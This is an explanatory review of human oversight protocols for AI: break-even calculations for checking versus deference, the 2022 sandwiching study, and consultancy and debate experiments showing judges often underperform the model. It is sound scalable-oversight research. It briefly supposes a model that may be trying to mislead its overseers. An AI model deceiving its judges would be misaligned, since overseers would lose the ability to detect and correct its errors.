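# Do simple human oversight protocols beat trusting the AI model being evaluated?

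## What does it mean for human checking to beat deference?

In a simple, common form of human oversight, an AI model answers a question and a person decides whether to accept the answer. The person's job is to catch the model's mistakes, but people also reject correct answers. In many experiments, they do this so often that the answers are less accurate after checking than before.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw the listing with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three automotive experts supplied the correct verdicts, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them. Four groups saw the advice in different amounts of detail, and their average scores ranged from 61.8%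 to 66.9%, below the 75% that someone could expect by always agreeing with the model.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors at the task. Researchers approach it by designing oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures that a judge follows, with or without AI help, to decide whether an AI's answer is right. The judge is the person who gives the final verdict, or a weaker model in that person's place. Some protocols are as simple as a chat with the model. Others are more elaborate, such as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Psychologists who study advice also use the word "judge". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes their "judge-advisor" framework, in which a judge receives advice and decides what to do with it. Oversight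 protocols are still used mostly in research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using one in production.

Plain deference means accepting the model's answer every time, so the human's accuracy equals the model's. Because deference takes no skill or time, a protocol that requires both is hard to justify unless it is more accurate.

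### Three claims that sound alike

When researchers report that a protocol "works", they may mean that judges using it beat unaided people, judges using another protocol, or the model alone. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

Beating the unaided person is the easiest standard to meet. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by following it every time. People with AI help can therefore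 beat unaided people even if their own judgment adds nothing. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, note that studies showing such gains often do not test whether the team also beat the AI. Complementarity means that a human-AI combination scores higher than either the human or the AI alone.

The pooled figure may somewhat understate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind it and finds that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they were right. There is tentative evidence that the studies with such feedback had better results, but an experiment that varies the feedback directly is needed to confirm that it helps.

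Comparisons between protocols help someone who has already decided to use a judge, but they don't show whether the best protocol beats having no judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, tests whether debate gives a weaker judge better labels than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, or than looking at the answer with no argument.

How closely consultancy resembles deference depends on which kind the researchers chose. In assigned consultancy, one AI argues to the judge for an answer it was given, which is correct half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several experiments in which judges did worse under this arrangement than under debate. But always believing an assigned consultant yields 50% accuracy however good the model is, so the comparison doesn't show how well deferring to the model's real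 answers would have done. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Always believing it is the same as deference, but a judge can disagree with the consultant and may do worse than it would.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that tests of oversight protocols should consider open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. In their own two experiments, they found no overall advantage for two simple protocols. They caution that these null results apply to the simple protocols and settings they tried, and provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly.

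### The break-even point

Whether checking beats the model alone depends on three quantities, measured on questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge does not. The first is the model's accuracy, *a*. The second is the correction rate, *c*, which is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the judge ends up right. The third is the spoiling rate, *s*, which is the share of the model's right answers on which the judge ends up wrong.

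The judge keeps a fraction 1 − *s* of the answers that the model got right, and rescues a fraction *c* of those it got wrong:

judged accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Plain deference scores *a*. Subtracting *a* from the line above leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*, the answers fixed minus the answers spoiled. Checking therefore wins only when

(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, which is the same as *a* < *c*/(*c* + *s*).

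The judge improves on the model below the break-even point, *c*/(*c* + *s*), and does worse than the model above it.

Suppose a judge corrects 40% of the model's errors and spoils 10% of its right answers. The break-even point is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. Here is what the same judge does to models of different quality:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers fixed, per 1,000 questions | Right answers spoiled, per 1,000 questions | Accuracy after checking |
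|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 60 | 70% |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 77.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| 99% | 4 | 99 | 89.5% |

The judge's skill is the same in every row, but the mix of right and wrong answers changes. A strong model leaves few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil, so a modest spoiling rate that did little harm with the weaker model now spoils more answers than the judge corrects. Accuracy after checking still rises as the model improves, but only half as fast as the model's own accuracy, and it can never pass 90%, because this judge would spoil a tenth of a perfect model's answers. To beat a 90% model, a judge's correction rate must be more than nine times its spoiling rate, and to beat a 99% model, it must be more than 99 times.

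*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) applies the same accounting to two-way decisions and derives some consequences. A judge who cannot tell right advice from wrong will override both at the same rate, so *c* equals *s* and the break-even point is 50%. On average, such a judge never beats a model that is right more than half the time. Even a perceptive judge can disagree too often. With a model that is 90% accurate, at most 10 answers in every 100 need overriding, so a judge who overrides more than 20 will do worse than the model even if those include every wrong answer.

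Real judges often have break-even points well below the accuracy of current models. In the used-car experiment, people overrode wrong advice 35% to 44% of the time and right advice 23% to 32% of the time, depending on the group. That puts the break-even point at roughly 57% to 61%, well below the model's 75% accuracy. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to do the same calculation. Participants who talked with a model before answering correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a correction rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71% against the model's 75%, which implies a spoiling rate of about 18% and a break-even point near 68%.

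### One kind of judge, two models

The table holds *c* and *s* fixed while the model changes, but people might rely more on a model they know to be good. Two experiments bear on this.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyzed data from an earlier study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's response. Some worked with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and others with Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference well within chance. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, clearly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. The workers treated the two models' answers in nearly the same way, and the difference in outcome came almost entirely from the models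 themselves.

Workers in the GPT-4o group lost accuracy by agreeing with the model too little. When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker went with the model 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and reached 87.7% accuracy, still slightly below the model alone.

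In the other experiment, people did trust a more accurate lie detector more, but far less than its accuracy warranted. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true or false. Each account came with a verdict from a made-up lie detector, which was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. The score was the chance of rating a random true account as more truthful than a random lie, so 0.5 is guessing. With the less accurate detector, people scored 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54. With the more accurate one, they scored 0.76, well below the detector's 0.90.

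Human checking can beat deference even when the model is strong, because the break-even point depends on the judge and the task and can be high. Vaccaro and colleagues cite two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's own accuracy. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so checking was more accurate than deferring.

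A judge also doesn't have to be good at the task unaided. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a question-answering contest in which people alone got little more than a third of the questions right and the best AI on the team got about three quarters, but the teams reached 81.7%. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the available AI answers, so the people mostly contributed by choosing well between them. Choosing between two answers is easier than judging a single answer with nothing to compare it to.

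### Biases, and which rate they affect

Several terms for human error recur in this literature. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a good user as one who avoids both. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved.

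Overreliance lowers the correction rate, and underreliance raises the spoiling rate. Published figures for overreliance and underreliance sometimes match these rates only loosely, because some researchers count only some of the cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, measures both kinds of error only where the user's first answer differed from the AI's.

Overreliance alone cannot make a judge less accurate than the model, because a judge who accepts everything the model says gets the same score as the model. To score lower, the judge has to change correct answers to wrong ones, and automation bias makes that less likely. Confirmation bias can lead a judge who starts from the model's answer to look for reasons to keep it, or a judge who has already formed a different view to look for reasons to reject it.

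Less overreliance is therefore a poor measure of whether checking beats deference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, where *c* is the rate of hits and *s* the rate of false alarms. A warier judge will usually have more of both. In the used-car experiment, the group that saw the most detailed advice, with explanations, caught fewer of the model's errors than the group that saw only the verdict (35% against 44%). But it also rejected fewer right answers, and its accuracy was five points higher. Its members agreed with the model more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad.

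### Why check at all?

If deference scores higher, the case for keeping a human judge has to rest on something other than average accuracy, such as law, ethics or safety. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these grounds rule out full automation in some settings. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes that legislators like to require effective human oversight even though research on its benefits is mixed.

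Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. When the model is 90% accurate, the judge in the table makes nine right answers wrong for every four errors fixed. This lowers accuracy, but it is worthwhile if the nine new mistakes are harmless and the four fixed ones would have injured someone.

The break-even rule requires knowing the model's accuracy, which an experimenter can measure on questions with known answers. But oversight matters most on questions no one can answer yet, where the model's record on old questions is weaker evidence, especially if the model may be trying to mislead. A judge who accepts everything would never notice if the model became less accurate on these questions, and could not provide a training signal to correct it.

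## Why did people chatting with a model outperform it in the first major experiment?

Researchers cannot test oversight on questions that nobody can answer yet, because they have no way to score the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a substitute called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get expert-quality answers from the model without the experts' help, and researchers use the experts' answers only for scoring. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get sound health advice from a language model trained on both good and bad medical writing. They cannot easily tell when the model is wrong, and experts will be in the same position if models surpass them.

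*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment based on this idea, run at the AI company Anthropic. In Cotra's full version, the non-experts could retrain the model and would work on it until they were satisfied, before experts inspected the result. In Bowman and colleagues' simpler version, participants could only chat with the model, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. The researchers regarded free chat as a trivial baseline against which others could later measure more serious protocols.

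### Two tests with an unreliable assistant

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. It was tested on four-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions at high-school, university and professional level, many of which require specialized knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find what they needed.

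Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. They could question the assistant however they liked and could reset the conversation, which erased the assistant's record of its earlier claims. The QuALITY instructions warned them that if they just asked for the answer, they would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right. They saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not, but their accuracy hardly rose between the first and second halves of the work.

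The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

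In the best method tried, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a scoring model picked the attempt to base the answer on. People using the model beat this method by about 10 points on both tasks, a clear case of complementarity. Every participant in the table scored above 71%.

Bowman and colleagues also reported a gain of up to 36 points over unaided people. That figure compares four-person votes on QuALITY, with each person's answer weighted by their confidence. For people answering individually, the gain was 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU.

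People became both more accurate and more confident with the model, and on MMLU they became overconfident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% alone to 80% with the model, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four people's combined vote reached the highest confidence the scoring allowed, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong.

### The two people left out

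The table includes only four of the five participants on each task. The fifth person on MMLU scored 84% unaided, against an average of 57% for the others. On QuALITY, the fifth scored 89%, against an average of 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide, and these two beat the model's best score without its help. The researchers found it hard to rule out cheating completely, but based on their other interactions with the two, they judged them to be unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

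The exclusion makes the model's help look more valuable than it was for the whole group. Someone who scores 84% alone can gain at most 16 points, and someone who scores 89% at most 11, so including them would have lowered the average gain. The exclusion probably did not inflate the margin over the model, since people this strong would presumably have beaten it with its help too. But it limits the result to people who know less than the model, and it leaves only four people per task, so one person could shift the average by several points.

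### Longer conversations, worse answers

Bowman and colleagues attributed much of the participants' success to skilled questioning. On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early. Others asked the assistant separately whether each answer choice was true or false, resetting the conversation after each one, and looked for inconsistencies.

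Recchia and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found that participants tended to do worse on questions where they sent more messages. On MMLU, they sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large). Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Participants were most accurate when they sent no messages, and less accurate when they had reset the conversation at least once.

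Bowman and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and the pattern was more pronounced in those transcripts. Participants sent an average of 3.61 messages before correct answers and 5.80 before wrong ones, and each additional message was associated with 15% lower odds of a correct answer. QuALITY showed no such pattern. In the original data, participants sent an average of 4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before wrong ones, and the stronger model made no significant difference.

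From this, Recchia and colleagues inferred that MMLU participants had often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can beat both the person and the model alone, even if the person never works out whether any of the model's claims are true. The researchers proposed that it explained some of the gain, then ran their own experiments on specialist questions that few participants could answer unaided.

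### Did people really know or defer?

The message counts are weak evidence for the strategy, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. People are often slower when they are wrong, even with no AI involved. Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues (2023), in *Faster ≠ Smarter*, call this finding robust, but note that it may arise simply because hard questions produce more of the wrong answers. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, correct answers to multiple-choice questions took 9.4 seconds on average and wrong ones took 10.7 seconds, and harder questions took longer overall.

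The extended version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues describes no adjustment for question difficulty. Its tests also treat about 400 answers as independent, although they came from four people who each answered the same 100 questions. The p-values therefore probably overstate how certain the relationship is.

Larger experiments give the strategy some support. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had hundreds of online workers answer MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning by chatting with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. In pilot runs, college mathematics was too hard for most workers, who tended to accept the model's first answer with little further conversation, so hard questions don't always make conversations longer.

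In one version of the main study, workers answered alone before they chatted with the model. After chatting, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is roughly what we would expect from people who keep the answers they know and accept the model's answers on the rest.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed the ChatBench conversations and compared people working on the same question to control for question difficulty. For a given amount of writing, people who spread it over more messages got worse responses from the model. But the worse responses may instead have led people to send more messages.

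A more direct check is to calculate what participants would have scored using the strategy. Alone, they got 57.2% of the MMLU questions right. If they guessed at random among the four choices whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had kept those answers and deferred on the remaining 57% to a model that was right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. With the model at its best (65.6%), they would have scored about 80%.

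Participants could therefore have achieved the whole gain on MMLU by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. However, the calculation favors this strategy because it assumes that the model was as accurate on the questions people couldn't answer as on the others. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so skilled questioning may have made up for lower model accuracy on those questions. Participants also didn't follow the strategy strictly, since deferring takes only one message and they usually sent several.

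### What the strategy is worth with a better model

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and defers to the model on the rest. If the model is 70% accurate, the pair gets the 30% right plus 70% of the remaining 70%, for a total of 79%, which is nine points more than the model alone. If the model is 95% accurate, the pair gets 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

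In general, if the person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model's accuracy is *a*, the pair scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*,

which is *k*(1 − *a*) more than the model alone, so the gain shrinks in proportion to the model's error rate.

This person has a correction rate of 30% and a spoiling rate of zero, which puts the break-even point at 100%: checking never makes the answers worse. But that depends on the person never being wrong about what they think they know. If they are right only a fraction *r* of the time on those questions, the gain becomes *k*(*r* − *a*), which is negative once the model is more accurate than they are on their own best subjects. The table gives the pair's accuracy when the person answers 30% of the questions:

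| Model alone | Pair, if the person is always right on those questions | Pair, if the person is right on 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 69% |
| 70% | 79% | 76% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

Even the middle column is optimistic for strong models. It assumes that the model is wrong as often on questions the person knows as on other questions, but a good model's remaining mistakes are likely to be mostly on questions the person knows little about. If all of them are, the person adds nothing. The person accepts whatever the model answers on every question outside their knowledge, so the strategy provides no oversight where an overseer most needs help.

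### What conversation can add

Some people did get more from the model than its unaided answers. Riedl and Weidmann found that on ChatBench questions the AI could not solve on its own, people chatting with it still did better than people working alone. Deferring to the model's usual answer on those questions would have been less accurate than guessing.

Being able to reply to the model seems to matter. The paper contrasts its result with older experiments in which an AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but people could not reply. In those experiments, people with AI advice did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

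However, much of the benefit came from getting better answers out of the model, and less from recognizing its wrong ones. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time when tested alone, but that people answered correctly after chatting with it. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the correct answer at some point. People may still have deferred to the model in these cases, but to an answer that their own prompts had drawn out.

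Whether people beat the model alone depends partly on how researchers question it. Riedl and Weidmann measured GPT-4o's solo accuracy at 71% and found that people using it did better. When Chang and colleagues let GPT-4o answer in its own words instead of with a single letter, it beat the people using it on all three levels of mathematics. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o answering this way alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, people did worse on 39% and better on 44%. The same concern applies to the 2022 MMLU result, because written-out reasoning and a few worked examples had already raised the model's score from 57% to 66% with no person involved. Better automatic prompting might have closed more of the gap.

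### The reading test

The result on QuALITY is harder to attribute to participants' own knowledge. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues accept that answering from prior knowledge would not have worked there. Participants could also check the assistant's answers against the story. One reliable method was to ask for a passage that contained the answer and then search the story to confirm that the quotation was real. When the assistant paraphrased, participants searched for distinctive words it had used and read the text around them.

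The scores alone still don't rule out a version of the strategy in which participants kept the answers they found by skimming and deferred to the model on the rest. Unaided participants got 48.6% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have found some answers by skimming. If they had deferred on the rest, they would have scored 72% with the model asked directly, or 77% with the model at its best. Participants who chatted with the model scored 76.8%. But they had only five minutes for both skimming and chatting, so those who spent their time questioning the assistant would have found fewer answers by themselves.

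The best-supported explanation is that people can outperform a model when they have a trustworthy text that contains the answer and the model helps them find the relevant passage. Checking a quotation is much easier than reading 5,000 words, and it works even if the reader doesn't trust the model. Participants found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message is, where no single passage settles the answer.

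## What happened when people could not know the answers themselves?

On MMLU, people could have reached their scores by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Recchia and colleagues wanted to test people without that advantage, so they chose questions few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

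The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, which their published paper treats as preliminary, people could only chat with the model. In the second, people could also check its answer online.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each answered four questions, each on a different subject. The model was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, from 2023. Before the experiment, the researchers asked it every question directly and recorded its answers. They then gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly, so a participant who always gave the recorded answer would have scored exactly 75%.

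Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then chatted with the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and stated their probabilities again. They could not look anything up elsewhere. A response counted as correct if the participant gave the right answer a probability above 50%. The instructions described the assistant as right most of the time but not always, and included the questioning tactics that had seemed to help in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

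Chatting with the model raised participants' scores from 55% to 71%. They still scored below the model's own 75%, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

Participants would have gained little by keeping the answers they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Their score of 55% on two-option questions is what we would expect if they knew 10% of the answers and guessed the others. The model was right 75% of the time, so keeping that 10% and deferring on the other 90% would have scored 77.5%. Participants also had no reliable way to tell which of their first answers to keep. When they said they were doing more than just guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, so choosing those answers over the model's would probably have lowered their accuracy.

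Participants had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On average, the chat multiplied the odds they gave to the model's recorded answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. But even when the model was wrong, talking to it typically made people believe it more.

To find out how participants had corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors, the researchers read those conversations:

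| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant exposed contradictions, pieced together the answer from the model's information, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the chat | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

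People therefore corrected about a fifth of the model's errors (40 of 192) through skilled questioning. A coin flip would have corrected half of them but also made half of the right answers wrong.

The 20 conversations in which the model changed its answer complicate the comparison with simply accepting its recorded answer. The model presumably sometimes switched from right to wrong too, in which case some of the spoiled answers came from people trusting what it told them in the chat.

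The researchers also tested whether a financial incentive would help by telling only half of the participants about a £6 bonus. They planned to show a model each participant's conversations and have it imitate the participant's questioning strategy on 72 similar questions. Participants would earn the bonus if their strategy raised that model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to participants' own accuracy or to how far they trusted the model.

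This was a weak test of motivation, because the bonus was small and rewarded strategies that a model could copy instead of directly rewarding correct answers. Nobody earned it. The participant who came closest had unusually long conversations with the model, and their strategy raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers suspect that the long exchanges made the model reconsider its first answer, much as asking it to reason step by step does. If so, the strategy improved the model's answers without showing a person how to judge them.

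### An argument for each answer

Before chatting, half of the participants also saw two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, similar to a debate with one turn per side. These participants scored 73%, which was not significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.37). The others scored 69%, which was significantly below it (p = 0.003). However, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly from each other, so this does not show that the arguments helped.

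The arguments may have helped on the questions that matter most for oversight, those where the model's recorded answer was wrong. Participants who had seen both arguments were more accurate on these questions (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss where the recorded answer was right. The recorded answer was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so even a 16-point improvement on them would have raised the overall score by only four points.

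A protocol that raised the correction rate without raising the spoiling rate would be valuable. But this analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data. In one planned test, the arguments did not significantly improve people's ability to move toward right answers and away from wrong ones (p = 0.48). The arguments more clearly increased people's general caution about the model. The odds they gave its answer rose about 2.9-fold during the experiment, compared with about fivefold for people who saw no arguments.

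That caution probably explains why the group with arguments had worse Brier scores. The Brier score measures how far someone's stated probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability the person gave an answer and 1 if that answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong, averaged over all questions. Someone who gives 80% to an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

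The group with arguments had an average score of 0.376, and the group without had an average of 0.329 (p = 0.006). The gap between the groups is easier to interpret than either score alone, because some researchers add up the errors for both answers, which doubles the score on two-option questions.

A better Brier score here need not mean better judgment. Two people who accept every answer from a model that is right three times out of four can get different scores. If the first always gives the model's answer a probability of 80% and the second always gives it 60%, they average 0.19 and 0.21. Neither can spot an error, but the first has the better score because 80% is closer to how often the model is right. Similarly, participants without the arguments trusted the model more, and it was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same trust could have given them the worse score.

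### Twenty minutes of research

For the main experiment, the researchers removed some obvious obstacles by hiring 106 UK-based freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task satisfactorily, paying them $17.50 per question, and letting them search the web. Each freelancer answered 48 questions, 12 from each subject, over several weeks. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions and checked that searching for them did not bring up the originals with their answers.

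The model was now gpt-4-0613, also from 2023. Participants gave their own probabilities, then read the model's reasoning and final answer, which was right on 75% of the questions. This is open consultancy, except that participants could not reply to the model. They adjusted their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question without using generative AI, and adjusted them one last time.

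For guidance, half of the participants also received six questions to research, written by the same model. The researchers had told the model that the answer might be wrong and might overlook something important. They asked it for questions that could be answered by searching the internet and would help someone choose between the two options. The model also rated the importance of each question.

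The guidance did not help. The researchers had planned to recruit in two waves, and the results differed between them:

| | Participants | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without guidance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 67 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 39 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both waves | 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a gain of about eight points, but scores varied so little that the data are also evidence against much smaller gains. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the plausible effect between a loss of about three points and a gain of about one, at least for these 48 questions.

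In the first wave, people with guidance did worse on all three of the researchers' main measures: accuracy, final confidence in the right answer, and how much that confidence had grown. The researchers then changed several things for the second wave. People earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they could stop researching once they felt more searching would not help, while those in the first wave had to spend any remaining time checking the model's other claims. The disadvantage disappeared, but with so many changes and only 39 people, it is impossible to say which change mattered, if any did. The bonus did not visibly help people without guidance, who scored 74% in both waves.

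Guidance also seems to have made people more cautious only when the model was right, which is the opposite of what an overseer needs. Both groups moved toward the model's answer by the same amount when it was wrong, but the group with guidance moved toward it less when it was right (p = 0.028, in another exploratory analysis).

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants became more confident in the model's answer when they read it. After researching it, they became more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with participants treating whatever agreed with the answer they had read as support for it.

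One of the Lojban questions shows how easily someone can collect support that proves nothing. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* in option A and *krixa* in option B. The model went through the sentence phrase by phrase, translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose A. A Lojban dictionary supports that choice, since it defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling.

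The model's first two research questions, both of which it marked high priority, were about the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*. Anyone who looked up both words could decide between the two translations. Two more questions were whether the opening phrase means "At the funeral, I" and whether a later phrase means "can only". Both phrases appear in both translations, so checking them cannot help anyone choose. Another question was whether Lojban has a better translation than these two, which doesn't help anyone choose either. The last was about nuances and idioms in general.

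Someone who checked the whole list would confirm several of the model's claims and might feel much surer of its answer, but only the two word meanings are relevant to the choice. The added confidence did no harm here because the model was right. But its translation of the shared phrases would have checked out just as well if it had been wrong about the one word that mattered. Even the dictionary could mislead someone who already believed in B, because its entry for *krixa* includes the word "crier".

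Participants' explanations fit this account. Many said they grew more confident when they found nothing that specifically contradicted the model. One person researched all the guiding questions, found no information against a wrong answer, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another researched a question about hearsay, which is testimony about what someone said outside court. They found several exceptions that seemed to make the evidence admissible, saw nothing pointing to the other option, and accepted the model's wrong answer.

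Becoming more confident after searching for an error and finding none is sometimes justified. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 75 of them right, and a careful search would expose 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the 90 remaining answers, 75 are right, so confidence in them should rise from 75% to 83%. If the search would expose only two or three of the wrong answers, confidence should rise to just 77%. The size of the increase should depend on how likely the search was to find an error if there was one. For a layperson with 20 minutes and a difficult legal question, that chance may be small.

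But even in the first case, average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should fall. Confidence rises to 83% for 15 of them and drops to almost nothing for the 10 that the search exposes, which brings the average down to about 50%. In the experiment it rose, so participants were either missing the evidence against the model, discounting it, or finding material that misled them.

Studies of ordinary web searches have found evidence of more than one of these problems. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged a random half to search online first. They used professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. Searching made people 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In a second experiment, people judged an article, then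 searched and judged it again. Of those who first recognized a false article as false, 17.6% switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who first believed it corrected themselves.

In these experiments, unlike in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, some people judged the articles without being encouraged to search. The experiments also suggest a different explanation. When Aslett and colleagues recorded what people saw on Google, they found that the harm was concentrated among those who got low-quality results. False stories often use distinctive phrases, and searching for these can bring up other unreliable sites that repeat the story, so even an open-minded reader could be misled. Pages about contract law or surgery are unlikely to be propaganda, but someone without training could still find an accurate page about a general rule and miss the exception that decides the case.

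People's beliefs can also influence the search results they get. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. People tended to choose search terms that leaned toward what they already believed, although the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.34). In a study where people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% reported searching to confirm their belief, and the pattern remained when they were excluded. People randomly assigned search terms such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad" ended up with different opinions depending on the term.

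Leung and Urminsky distinguish narrow searching from a second form of confirmation bias, in which people see evidence on both sides but pay more attention to the side they favor. A protocol that shows people a wider range of evidence can fix the first problem but may do little about the second. In their studies, changing the search tool to return broader results did more to change people's minds than prompting them to correct for their own narrow searches, which had limited effect.

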